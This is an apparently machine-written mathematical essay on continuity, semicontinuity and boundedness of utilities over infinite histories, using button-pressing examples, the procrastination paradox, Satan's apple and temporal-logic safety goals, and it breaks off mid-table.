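# Regularity conditions on preferences over infinite histories: continuity, semicontinuity and boundedness for an aligned agent

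## Infinite histories and the conditions that preferences over them can meet

A regularity condition on preferences limits how abruptly a ranking of outcomes may change when the outcomes change slightly. Economists and decision theorists have long imposed such conditions on consumers and planners. The same issue arises for artificial agents, and it is harder when the agent has no fixed last day, because an outcome is then an endless sequence of events. Some rankings of endless sequences leave an agent with no best plan, while others make its expected values undefined or give it a reason to put off an important act forever. Continuity, semicontinuity and boundedness are the usual remedies, but each excludes some rankings. This matters for an aligned agent, meaning one that acts on the values of the people it serves, because those people may hold one of the excluded rankings.

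### Histories, policies and expected utility

In the standard model, the agent picks an action at each time step and the environment returns an observation. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and outgoing data packets, and whose observations are camera and sensor readings. A *history* is an infinite sequence of actions and observations, and a *prefix* is a finite opening part of one. The sets of possible actions and observations are finite. Leike defends this assumption as natural because an agent takes in and gives out only a finite amount of information per step.

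A *policy* π is a complete rule of conduct, which gives each action a probability after every prefix. An environment μ does the same for observations. Together they fix the probability of every prefix by multiplication:

P(a₁o₁…aₙoₙ) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · … · μ(oₙ | a₁o₁…aₙ)

A single infinite history usually has probability zero, so a distribution over infinite histories must be built from the probabilities of their finite prefixes. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem shows that a policy and an environment induce a probability distribution over infinite histories that agrees with the probability of every prefix (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

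A *utility function* U assigns each history a real number, and the agent ranks policies by the expected value of U under this distribution, written E_π[U]. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, usually builds U from a reward at every step, but the definitions and proofs below do not require this.

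All the examples use one toy case. At each step, an agent either presses a button or waits. The agent observes nothing, so a history is just an infinite sequence of actions, such as wait, wait, press, wait, and so on.

### When two histories are close

Continuity requires a notion of closeness. In the *prefix topology*, two histories are close when they agree for a long time from the start. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) uses the usual distance, 2^(−L), where L is the length of the longest prefix the two histories share. Two button histories that differ at the first step are at distance 1. If they first differ at step 11, the distance is 2^(−10), about a thousandth. The histories "first press at step n" therefore converge to the history "never press" as n grows.

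With finitely many actions and observations this space is *compact*, which means here that for any infinite collection of histories, there is at least one history that has infinitely many of them within every positive distance of it. The button histories, for example, form a tree that forks in two at every step, and each history is an endless path through it. Given infinitely many of these paths, at least one of the two first branches carries infinitely many of them. At the next fork on that branch, at least one side again carries infinitely many, and so on. Following these branches gives a path that is itself a history, and infinitely many of the chosen histories share any given prefix of it. The argument fails if a fork can have infinitely many branches. If the first action can be any whole number, we can choose one history that begins with 1, one that begins with 2, and so on. These all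 lie at distance 1 from one another, so no history has infinitely many of them arbitrarily close to it.

### Continuity, semicontinuity and boundedness

U is *continuous* if for every ε > 0 there is a step H such that any two histories with the same first H steps differ in utility by at most ε. For example, if each press at step t adds 2^(−t) to U, then all presses after step 10 together add at most 2^(−10).

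The textbook definition looks weaker because it lets H depend on the history. Yang and colleagues point out that the two definitions coincide on a compact space, by the Heine–Cantor theorem, and the tree shows why. Call a prefix bad if two of its continuations differ in utility by more than ε. If there were bad prefixes of every length, they would form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each fork. Such a tree contains an infinite path, which is a history at which U would also fail the textbook definition.

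U is *upper semicontinuous* if it may jump up at the limit of a sequence of histories but never down. That is, if the histories hₙ converge to h, then U(h) ≥ lim sup U(hₙ). Grand-Clément defines the property through open sets. For histories, that definition means that whenever U(h) is below some level y, some prefix of h already guarantees a utility below y. For example, let U be 1 if the agent never presses and 0 if it ever does. Histories in which the agent first presses at step n have utility 0 for every n, but as n grows they converge to the history in which it never presses, which has utility 1. If the agent does press, the prefix ending with that press already guarantees a utility of 0.

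U is *lower semicontinuous* if it may jump down at a limit but never up, so that U(h) ≤ lim inf U(hₙ) whenever the histories hₙ converge to h. For example, let U be 1 if the agent presses at least once and 0 if it never does. Each history in which the agent first presses at step n has value 1, but as n grows these histories converge to the one in which it never presses, which has value 0. With this U, any success can be observed at some finite step.

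A function is continuous if it is both upper and lower semicontinuous. Some functions are neither. For example, if U is 1 when the agent presses infinitely often and 0 otherwise, no finite prefix of a history determines its value. U can jump up at any history with infinitely many presses and down at any history with only finitely many.

U is *bounded* if all its values lie between two fixed numbers, as they do in every example so far. U is unbounded if, for example, it equals the number of the step at which the agent first presses, or 0 if the agent never presses.

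### Continuity in time and continuity in probability

Decision theorists also use "continuity" for conditions on preferences over gambles. Under the *Archimedean axiom*, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. One of several related axioms, listed in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021), requires that, when x is better than y, a small enough chance of any third thing z can be mixed into x without making it worse than y. These axioms all concern small changes in probability, not the distant future.

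A ranking can violate the Archimedean axiom even when all histories have the same finite length. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023), which calls the axiom "interpolation", gives an example in this setting where some event is an unacceptable risk. Any gamble with a positive chance of the event ranks below every gamble with none, and expected value ranks the safe gambles. A mixture of a good safe outcome with a probability p of disaster then beats a poor safe outcome at p = 0 but loses to it at any p above 0. No value of p makes the two equally good, which violates the axiom. Optimal policies can still exist for such rankings, although no reward function expresses the rankings.

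Preferences can also satisfy the Archimedean axiom without being continuous over histories, so neither condition implies the other. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent presses at least once and 0 otherwise. Preferences that rank gambles by the expected value of this utility satisfy the axiom, but the utility is discontinuous at "never press".

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a complete and transitive ranking of gambles is a ranking by the expected value of some U, provided that it satisfies the Archimedean axiom and independence. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, never reverses their order. Hosoya (2023), in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions*, points out that the theorem involves no notion of closeness between outcomes, so it implies nothing about whether U is continuous. Guaranteeing a continuous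 U requires a stronger condition on the ranking. If each gamble in one sequence is at least as good as the corresponding gamble in another, and both sequences converge, then the first limit must be at least as good as the second. Convergence here means that the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges. A complete and transitive ranking satisfies both this condition and independence exactly when it ranks gambles by the expected value of a continuous and bounded U.

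Hosoya thinks requiring utility to be bounded is too strong for ordinary economics, where the square root and the logarithm are common utility functions for money and neither has an upper limit. The objection has much less force for infinite histories, because a continuous U on them is bounded anyway.

### A continuous utility is always bounded

To prove that continuity makes U bounded, set ε = 1. Continuity then gives a step H such that any two histories with the same first H steps have utilities within 1 of each other. With k possible action-observation pairs, there are k^H prefixes of length H. Choose one history for each prefix. Every history shares its first H steps with one of the chosen histories, so its utility is within 1 of that history's utility. Since there are finitely many chosen histories, U is bounded.

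The result implies that an unbounded U must be discontinuous somewhere. To find where, pick histories with utilities above 1, above 2, above 3 and so on. Compactness guarantees a history to which infinitely many of them are arbitrarily close, and U is discontinuous at any such history. For "the step of the first press", that history is "never press". The result depends on the sets being finite. If the first action could be any whole number, the utility "the number chosen first" would be unbounded but still continuous, since the first step determines it. A bounded U can also be discontinuous, as the utilities with values 0 and 1 show, so the converse is false.

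### An upper semicontinuous utility has a best policy

If U is upper semicontinuous and bounded above, an optimal policy exists in every environment. The proof needs a compact space of policies and an expected utility that is upper semicontinuous on it.

Policies are close when they give nearly the same action probabilities after every short prefix. Grand-Clément uses Tychonoff's theorem, which says that any product of compact spaces is compact, to prove that the space of policies is compact. The theorem applies because a policy picks, for each of countably many prefixes, one point from the compact set of probability distributions over actions. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an elementary proof for policies that never randomise. It defines the distance between two policies as e^(−T), where T is the first step at which they differ. There are only finitely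 many ways to act during the first t steps, and the rest of the proof is much like the one for the tree of histories.

To analyze expected utility, let Uₙ(h) be the supremum of U over all histories that share the first n steps of h. A longer prefix leaves fewer continuations, so U₁ ≥ U₂ ≥ U₃ ≥ …, and every Uₙ ≥ U. Upper semicontinuity implies that Uₙ(h) converges to U(h), because for any y > U(h), some prefix of h keeps the utility of every continuation below y, and Uₙ(h) ≤ y from that length on.

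The expected value of Uₙ is a finite sum over the prefixes of length n, where each term is a prefix's probability times its value. By the product formula above, this sum is a polynomial in finitely many of the policy's action probabilities, so it is a continuous function of the policy.

By the monotone convergence theorem, E_π[Uₙ] decreases to E_π[U] as n grows. This is the only step in the proof that uses the upper bound on U. Expected utility is therefore the infimum of a family of continuous functions of the policy, so it is upper semicontinuous. By Weierstrass's theorem, an upper semicontinuous function on a nonempty compact space attains its maximum, so an optimal policy exists.

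The condition "bounded above" adds no restriction here because, again by Weierstrass's theorem, a real-valued upper semicontinuous U on the compact space of histories has a largest value. U may still have no lower bound. In that case some policies have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the proof holds without changes.

Other authors reach the same result by using the set of distributions over histories, rather than the set of policies, as the compact space. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) traces the compactness of this set to Schäl (1975) and credits Balder (1989) with extending the result to agents whose available actions depend on the past. *The Persuasion Duality* (2019) gives the remaining steps for a quite different problem in economics. If a function is upper semicontinuous and bounded above, its expected value is upper semicontinuous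 in the distribution, so a maximum exists.

The theorem also holds when the agent knows only that the environment belongs to some set. Grand-Clément considers an agent that rates each policy by its worst expected return over such a set, and proves that a best policy exists for discounted rewards whatever the set is. The argument extends to every U covered here because an infimum of upper semicontinuous functions is upper semicontinuous.

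Upper semicontinuity is sufficient for a best policy and not necessary. "Press at least once" violates it, and pressing at once is optimal.

### The value judgement in the prefix topology

Each of these results depends on the choice of the prefix topology, and that choice has ethical content because it treats every change in the distant future as small. Andrade, Bastianello and Orrillo (2026), in *Future-blindness and the product topology*, quote the economist Svensson's 1980 remark that a continuity assumption "also reflects a value judgement", and they identify that judgement. They study preferences over infinite streams of consumption, and call a preference eventually blind if, whenever stream x is better than stream y, there is a date after which no improvement to y can reverse the order, even if improvements that start later are larger. They prove that the prefix topology (which they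 call the product topology) is the finest locally convex topology for which every continuous preference is eventually blind.

That result is more restrictive than it needs to be for an agent with finitely many actions and observations. The streams of Andrade and colleagues have no common upper bound, so even a discounted sum that halves the weight of each successive period is discontinuous on them. For example, a stream that is zero until period k and then 2^(k+1) in every later period is worth exactly 1, however large k is. With finite sets of actions and observations, the value at each step is bounded, so later values can't keep growing to offset the discounting, and discounted sums are continuous.

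Continuity means that for any ε there is a step H after which everything that happens, taken together, is worth at most ε. Someone who thinks a first press is equally bad however late it comes rejects continuity, because "never press" is then better by the same fixed margin than all the histories that approach it. Continuity doesn't limit how late H can be. For an ε of one thousandth, H may be the trillionth step, and the steps before it may all count the same.

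A finer topology makes more utility functions continuous. Economists use one called the supremum topology, in which a change is equally large whenever it occurs. But the space of histories is not compact in this topology, so the existence proof above no longer applies.

### What a condition may be wanted for

There are five different things that people want from these conditions, and a condition that delivers one of them may do nothing for another.

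- **A best policy exists.** Upper semicontinuity is enough for this.
- **Good single steps add up to a good whole.** A *value-preserving policy* never takes a step that lowers the best expected utility still attainable, and one would like such a policy to end up with that utility. Under "press at least once" it may not. Waiting one more step never lowers the attainable value of 1, but waiting for ever (*perpetual deferral*) yields 0, even though a best policy exists.
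- **Expected utility is defined.** It is enough that U is bounded and measurable, a technical property that every semicontinuous function has. Yang and colleagues restrict themselves to bounded objectives for this reason, and Leike keeps rewards between 0 and 1 because a discounted sum of unbounded rewards may diverge.
- **The goal can be learned from finite data.** The standard here is that an algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, from a number of samples that it can bound without knowing the environment's probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that continuity suffices, and also that it is not necessary.
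- **The goal can be computed.** Continuity says that a suitable H exists and gives no procedure for approximating U. Let a press at step t add 2^(−t) if the t-th computer program eventually halts, and nothing otherwise. This U is continuous, but a program that could approximate it to any accuracy would solve the halting problem, which no program can. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore assume separately that a program can approximate U from below. Their proof that the same then holds for a cautious form of expected utility is close to a mirror image of the existence proof above, with the infimum over each prefix in place of the supremum.

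## The button that can always be pressed later

An agent that can always postpone an act may never perform it, even if it wants the act done and makes no mistake at any single step. This can happen with a button under either of two payoff rules. Under the *growing prize*, a first press at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, which is 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. Under the *flat prize*, a first press is worth 1 whenever it comes. Never pressing is worth 0 under both rules.

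### Two payoffs and one bad habit

The growing prize has no best policy. Let pₜ be the probability that a policy first presses at step t. The policy's expected utility is Σ pₜ(1 − 1/t), which is below 1 because the probabilities add up to at most 1 and every factor 1 − 1/t is below 1. But a policy that is certain to first press at step t has expected utility 1 − 1/t, so the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting longer. Any policy that presses with positive probability, randomised or not, would do better if it delayed every press by one step.

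With the flat prize, many policies are optimal. The agent can press the button at once, or it can toss a coin at every step and press on heads, since the probability of getting tails forever is zero.

The *attainable value* V after a prefix is the supremum of the expected utilities that policies can still reach from there. Suppose the agent checks its steps one at a time and follows a value-preserving policy, one whose steps never lower V. Under the growing prize, V is 1 until the agent presses, and a press at step t cuts it to 1 − 1/t. Waiting is therefore the only value-preserving move at every step, but waiting for ever yields 0, the least any policy can get. Under the flat prize, neither waiting nor pressing lowers V, so every policy is value-preserving, and an agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting gets 0.

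### The jump at "never press"

The flat prize is the "press at least once" utility of the previous section, which is lower but not upper semicontinuous. The growing prize is also lower but not upper semicontinuous, because its value rises towards 1 as the first press comes later but is 0 at "never press". It is continuous at every other history, because the first press fixes the utility permanently.

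There are two ways to remove the jump. If "never press" were also worth 1, both utilities would be continuous, and waiting for ever would be a perfectly good policy. Alternatively, "never press" could stay at 0 while the prize for a late press shrinks towards 0, say as 2^(−t). In general, upper semicontinuity requires "never" to be at least as good as the limit of ever later successes. Someone might want a disease eradicated, not care when, and count its surviving for ever as a real loss. Their utility would violate the condition. Many ordinary goals have this form, so the condition is a substantial restriction.

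### What upper semicontinuity guarantees

If U is bounded and upper semicontinuous, then in every environment, every value-preserving policy is optimal. To prove this, let V(hₙ) be the attainable value after the first n steps of a history h, and V₀ the attainable value at the start.

A value-preserving policy π keeps the average of V constant, so E_π[V(hₙ)] = V₀ for every n. No policy can get more from the first n steps of h than Uₙ(h), the supremum of U over all their continuations, so V(hₙ) ≤ Uₙ(h). As in the existence proof above, Uₙ(h) decreases to U(h) as n grows, so lim sup V(hₙ) ≤ U(h) for every history h.

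The last ingredient is the reverse Fatou lemma. For a sequence of functions with a common finite upper bound, the lim sup of the expected values is at most the expected value of the lim sup. Since U is bounded, the lemma applies, and

V₀ = lim sup E_π[V(hₙ)] ≤ E_π[lim sup V(hₙ)] ≤ E_π[U].

No policy earns more than V₀, so π is optimal.

In the button example, the proof fails at only one step. Along the history "never press", V(hₙ) and Uₙ(h) both equal 1 for every n, but U(h) is 0, so Uₙ(h) does not converge to U(h).

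When the set of actions is finite, a value-preserving policy always exists, because at every prefix at least one action keeps V at its current level. Under upper semicontinuity, the agent therefore acts optimally by choosing such an action each time. If the agent sometimes chooses worse actions, but its average losses in V add up to at most ε over an infinite history, the same proof gives E_π[U] ≥ V₀ − ε.

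The converse holds without semicontinuity. For any bounded U, an optimal policy never lowers V at a prefix it reaches with positive probability, because no later choice could make up for the loss.

### Thrifty and equalizing strategies

Dubins and Savage analysed the same problem for gamblers in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. They called a strategy *thrifty* if it never gives away attainable value, and *equalizing* if the value it keeps attainable turns into actual payoff in the long run. A strategy is optimal exactly when it is both. They required probabilities to be only finitely additive. Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, carried their result over to the usual countably additive probabilities, which the proof above also assumes.

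The lecture notes *Thirfty and equalizing policies* (2023) give a short proof for discounted rewards, and it works equally well for histories. For any policy π,

V₀ ≥ lim E_π[V(hₙ)] ≥ E_π[U].

The policy is thrifty if the first inequality is an equality and equalizing if the second is. For an agent that waits forever at the button, the three numbers are 1, 1 and 0. Its policy is thrifty, since it never makes what the notes call an "immediate, irremediable" mistake, but it is not equalizing. Upper semicontinuity makes every policy equalizing, so every thrifty policy is then optimal. *Martingale approach to stochastic differential games of control and stopping* (2008) has a similar result for a class of continuous-time games, in which any thrifty control strategy is optimal.

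Some environments make every policy equalizing without any condition on U. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, study a system that should reach a target before it leaves a safe region, such as an aircraft that should reach its destination without colliding. As with the flat prize, success counts the same whenever it comes. They rule out waiting for ever by assuming that the system reaches the target or leaves the safe region in finite time under every policy that depends only on the current state and time. Under this assumption, they prove that an optimal policy exists.

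The button has this feature if it may break. Suppose it breaks with probability δ between one step and the next, and a broken button yields 0. Under the flat prize, waiting one step now lowers V from 1 to 1 − δ, so the agent presses at once. Under the growing prize, waiting at step t is worthwhile only if (1 − δ)(1 − 1/(t+1)) exceeds 1 − 1/t, which simplifies to δ < 1/t². If δ is one in ten thousand, the best policy is to press at step 100 or, equally well, step 101, and its expected value is about 0.98. But this solution depends on the risk of breakage. If the agent found a way to make the button unbreakable, waiting another step would again lose nothing under the flat prize and gain something under the growing prize.

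### Checking a step against one's own future choices

V measures what the agent could achieve later, which may differ from what it will achieve. Game theorists usually apply another one-step test. They fix a complete policy, including its choices at prefixes it never reaches, and ask whether changing the action at any single prefix would raise expected utility from there on. Waiting for ever fails this test under both prizes, because a single press at step 2 raises the payoff from 0 to 0.5 under the growing prize and from 0 to 1 under the flat one.

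If U is bounded and lower semicontinuous, any policy π that passes this test is optimal. Let π′ be any other policy, and let π′ₙ follow π′ for n steps and π from then on. No single change to π helps, so by backward induction from step n, π′ₙ is no better than π. The expected utility of π′ₙ is at least the expected value, under π′, of the infimum of U over all continuations of the first n steps. This lower bound rises to E_π′[U] as n grows because U is lower semicontinuous, so π′ is no better than π.

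According to *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012), the standard literature proves the principle for infinite games only under strong continuity assumptions, which amount to discounting beyond some finite horizon. *Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) uses a weaker condition called lower-convergence for a closely related test.

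Checking against V is reliable when U is upper semicontinuous, and checking against one's own policy is reliable when U is lower semicontinuous. The second check can fail badly for an upper semicontinuous goal. Let U be 1 if the agent never presses and 0 otherwise, and consider the policy of pressing at every step. Refraining once doesn't change U, because the agent will press at the next step anyway. The policy therefore passes the second check with a utility of 0, even though V falls from 1 to 0 at the first press.

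When the prize keeps growing, no policy can pass the second test, because a policy that passed would be optimal and no optimal policy exists. An agent that correctly predicts its own behaviour will therefore want to revise any plan it adopts.

### The procrastination paradox

In agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised AI agents, the flat prize became known through Eliezer Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox* of 2013, which concerns agents that must decide whether to trust their successors. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this kind. It has a fallback action for every observation and a suggester, a clever component that it does not fully trust. The suggester may propose another action, with a formal proof that the action has at least as high an expected utility as the fallback.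 If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action.

Let the fallback be to press. The argument for waiting then goes as follows:

1. If the agent waits, it will be in the same situation at the next step, running the same program.
2. At that step it will either press, or wait because it has found a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing.
3. Whatever the agent proves is true.
4. In either case the button will be down eventually, so waiting now is worth 1.
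5. Pressing now is also worth 1. The agent therefore has a proof that waiting is at least as good, and it waits.

The argument is equally available at every later step, so the agent never presses.

The problem is step 3. Written as an axiom, it lets a theory T prove, for every statement φ, that φ is true if T proves φ. When φ is "0 = 1", the axiom amounts to the claim that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. Löb's theorem gives a stronger result, that if T proves "φ is true if T proves φ" for some particular φ, then T already proves φ. An agent with the axiom could therefore prove that every possible action is at least as good as its fallback.

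Without the axiom the agent faces the opposite problem, the *Löbian obstacle*. An agent that relies on ordinary set theory cannot prove that a successor relying on the same theory will act safely, so it cannot justify even harmless changes to its own code. This helps in the button problem, because an agent that cannot justify waiting by proof presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox, as some proposals do. *Vingean Reflection*, an overview of this research, says that a design called Marcello's Waterfall trusts its future self and so defers for ever, while a modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids this.

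Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. They also sketch results on when expected-utility maximisers keep their properties over time. However, probabilistic reasoning does not necessarily avoid the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system, by Christiano and colleagues, is subject to it in almost the same form as the proof-based agents.

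The paradox also arises with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. With one agent at each time step, let qᵢ be the probability, according to the oracle, that agent i or some later agent presses. Agent i must press if qᵢ₊₁ is below 1 and may do either if it equals 1. If some qᵢ were below 1, qᵢ₊₁ would be too, because a press by a later agent counts towards both. Agent i would then have to press, making qᵢ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every qᵢ equals 1, and no agent has to press. The oracle can therefore assign probability 1 to a future press in a world where nobody ever presses, because each qᵢ is consistent with qᵢ₊₁.

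Fallenstein suggested restricting utilities to continuous functions of the actions, so that sufficiently late actions matter very little. Let bₙ be the agent's estimate at step n of the expected utility of its own future conduct. The estimates are consistent with one another only if b₀ equals the expected value of bₙ for every n. Under the flat prize, an agent that waits forever can hold bₙ = 1 at every step without inconsistency. Suppose we also require bₙ to lie between the infimum and the supremum of U over all continuations of the prefix so far. If U is continuous, both bounds converge to U(h), so b₀ must equal the true expected utility E_π[U], and the agent can no longer sustain a false estimate by making further false estimates later.

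Vanessa Kosoy proposed upper semicontinuity, a weaker condition than continuity, to avoid the paradox. It makes the upper bound converge to U(h), so the agent cannot overestimate its own future conduct, and perpetual deferral depends on that overestimate. Upper semicontinuity also excludes fewer values. For example, "Civilisation never ends" is an upper semicontinuous goal but not a continuous one.

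Upper semicontinuity still allows underestimates, which matter when each agent in a chain takes the behaviour of later agents as given. If the goal is that nobody ever presses the button, all of them may press it, because each correctly expects the next one to press it anyway. Kosoy's condition is therefore enough for an agent that judges its steps by V, but one that judges them by forecasting what its successors will do needs continuity or some way of coordinating with them.

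Continuity has another use in the partial solutions that Fallenstein and Soares discuss. The simplest one starts from set theory, T₀, and builds a series of theories, each with an added axiom that the one before it is reliable. An agent using T₇ can trust a successor using T₆, but after seven rewrites the successor uses T₀ and has no lower theory to move to. A better construction has an endless sequence of theories, all of them true, in which an agent using one theory can trust a successor using the next about statements of the form "for every time l, P(l) holds", where a computer can check each instance, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time l". If a statement of this form is false, the failure shows up at some finite time. "The agent will press the button some day" does not have this form, because no finite wait refutes it.

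With discounted rewards between 0 and 1, the comparison "action a is at least as good as the fallback" takes the required form. It holds exactly when, for all times T and T′, the discounted rewards from a up to T, plus the most that later rewards could add, are at least the discounted rewards from the fallback up to T′. The most that later rewards could add shrinks to zero as T grows, so the discounted sum is continuous.

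A good objection to blaming the utility function for any of this is that the fault lies in the self-trust argument, which is an induction with no base case. Each claim that a press will come rests on the same claim about the next step, without ever reaching a press. If every chain of successors has to end, because time runs out or because the theories count down from T₇, the last agent has nobody to defer to and presses the button. This diagnosis seems right for the procrastination paradox itself, where the agent has a false belief about its future and an excellent policy is available. Repairing the reasoning is also better than changing the goal, if the goal came from people who meant it.

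But the objection does not apply to the growing prize, where an agent with perfect logic and true beliefs still has no best policy. It also does not help an agent that uses V under the flat prize. That agent correctly believes at every step that it could still get 1, so it needs a rule for ties or a test based on what it will do.

### Satan's apple

The button is a fairly mild case, because waiting for ever fails the second test. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes a problem in which the disastrous policy passes both. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces and offers them to Eve. She keeps whatever she takes, but God expels her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. She cares first about staying and second about eating as much apple as possible. Whatever she does with the other pieces, taking piece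 1 gives her more apple and makes no difference to whether she stays. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and is expelled.

Let piece n be a fraction 2^(−n) of the apple, and let U be the fraction eaten, minus 10 if Eve takes infinitely many pieces. Taking the first n pieces is worth 1 − 2^(−n), and taking all of them is worth −9. Taking each piece keeps the attainable value at 1, so Eve passes the test based on V. She also passes the other test, because refusing any single piece while taking all the others would only mean eating less apple. She can pass both tests and still end up with −9 because U is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous. It jumps down at "take everything", and it jumps up at every finite selection, since each finite selection is a limit of selections that agree with it for longer and longer and then take all the rest.

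Eve's preferences about the apple resemble cyclic preferences. She prefers one piece to none, two to one, and so on, but she prefers none to the limit of the sequence. A trader could charge her a small fee for each improvement and another fee to undo the result.

Arntzenius and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem. In one, Eve chooses her whole selection at once, and Satan's argument is invalid. In a finite problem, if an option is better whatever else she chooses, then every best overall choice includes it. Here no overall choice is best, so that inference fails. The most useful advice is to take some very large finite number of pieces.

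If she decides piece by piece, the answer depends on whether she can bind herself. An Eve who can commit irrevocably to the first million pieces is as well off as if she chose everything at once. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she cannot commit, and is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. Resolving to stop after a million does not help, because she will have a compelling reason to take the next piece when it is offered. They compare her to an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others recommend, so he should recommend taking piece 37. In their view, Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational.

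The binding must also be extremely reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with observing that if Eve has an independent chance of 0.0000001 of taking each later piece despite her commitment, she will take infinitely many with probability 1. Under the flat prize, such slips would help an agent at the button. If it means to wait for ever but presses by accident with the same tiny probability at each step, it will eventually press with probability 1 and earn the full prize.

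Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence of standard decision theory. The defence relies on the principle that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, and he argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. Whether the rule is at fault matters less to someone designing an agent, who may be able to build in the capacity to commit. Binding also leaves the agent's values unchanged, whereas imposing a regularity condition would change any values that violate it. Arntzenius and colleagues would take that as a reason to prefer binding. They call excluding awkward cases, for instance by requiring bounded utility, a "craven line of retreat". Requiring bounded utility would not help here anyway, because the utilities for the apple and for both buttons are already bounded.

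### Settling for nearly the best

When no policy is best, an agent might aim for an *ε-optimal* one, whose expected utility is within ε of the attainable value. An agent that commits once can do this easily. For the growing prize with ε = 0.01, it can commit to pressing at step 100 and earn 0.99.

An agent that makes a new plan at every step can choose an ε-optimal plan each time and still earn nothing. The plan "wait for 100 steps, then press" is always worth at least 0.99, which is within 0.01 of the best attainable value, so it is ε-optimal whenever the agent considers it. The agent adopts this plan, waits one step, and then adopts it again, counting the 100 steps from the new step. Because it does this at every step, it never presses the button.

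*Submixing and Shift-invariant Stochastic Games* (2014) distinguishes strategies that are ε-optimal from the initial state and strategies that stay ε-optimal however play has begun, which it calls ε-subgame-perfect. The plan "press at step 100, or at the first opportunity after that" is ε-subgame-perfect. *Renewal Plans and Persistent Optimality in Countably Additive Gambling* constructs, for general utility functions, plans that remain conditionally ε-optimal along every history, by piecing together plans that are good at single time periods. So the replanning agent has a suitable plan available, and its mistake is to keep replacing one acceptable plan with another.

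One remedy is to keep the current plan unless some alternative would gain more than ε. An agent that plans to press at step 100 will do so, because no delay can gain it more than 0.01. The same rule lets Eve stop after seven pieces, when less than a hundredth of the apple is left. This rule is much weaker than irrevocable binding, but it requires her to turn down an eighth piece that she would rather have. Arntzenius and colleagues would count turning it down as a mistake.

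Another idea is to let the agent give up a little attainable value at each step. If the allowance is constant, the losses can add up, so an agent that may lose 0.01 per step can lose a value of 1 in a hundred steps. Allowances of ε/2ⁿ at step n avoid this because they total at most ε, and for an upper semicontinuous U the agent then ends within ε of the best. But under the growing prize, pressing at step n loses 1/n, which always exceeds ε/2ⁿ, so the agent waits forever. More generally, for any allowances that total less than 1, there is a prize that rises towards 1 so slowly that pressing always loses more than the agent may give up.

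## Avoiding a catastrophe for ever

Suppose an agent's utility U is 1 if a particular catastrophe never happens and 0 if it does. This is the "never press" utility with the catastrophe in place of the press, so it is upper but not lower semicontinuous. A best policy therefore exists in every environment, and an agent that never lowers the attainable value follows one.

Even the best policy may have a very low expected utility. If pₜ is the probability that the catastrophe strikes at step t, given that it has not struck before, then the probability of avoiding it for ever is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… When every pₜ is below 1, this product is positive exactly when the sum of the pₜ is finite. A risk of 1% in the first century that halves in each later century leaves a 98% chance of avoiding the catastrophe for ever. A constant risk, however small, leaves no chance. If every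 policy faces such a risk, all policies have an expected utility of 0 and are therefore optimal, including one that causes the catastrophe at once. Someone who prefers a later catastrophe to an earlier one needs a utility function with more than two values.

### Goals in temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for describing infinite sequences of events. Computer scientists first used it to verify that systems behave as intended. Researchers in reinforcement learning have adopted it because it is often hard to write a reward function that captures what a designer wants.

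An LTL formula starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as c for "the catastrophe is happening". It combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and with operators for time. X φ means that φ holds at the next step, F φ that it holds now or at some later step, and G φ that it holds now and at every later step. The goal that the catastrophe never happens is G ¬c. Operators can be nested, as in G F b, which means that at every step b is true then or at some later step, so b is true infinitely often. The remaining operator is "until".

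Each formula gives a utility of 1 to histories that satisfy it and 0 to all others, so a policy's expected utility is the probability that its history satisfies the formula. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a hierarchy of seven classes of formulas, which Manna and Pnueli published in 1987. Four of these classes are enough for this section.

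| Goal | Formula | Class | Upper semicontinuous | Lower semicontinuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe never happens | G ¬c | safety | yes | no |
| The agent eventually reaches the target | F g | guarantee | no | yes |
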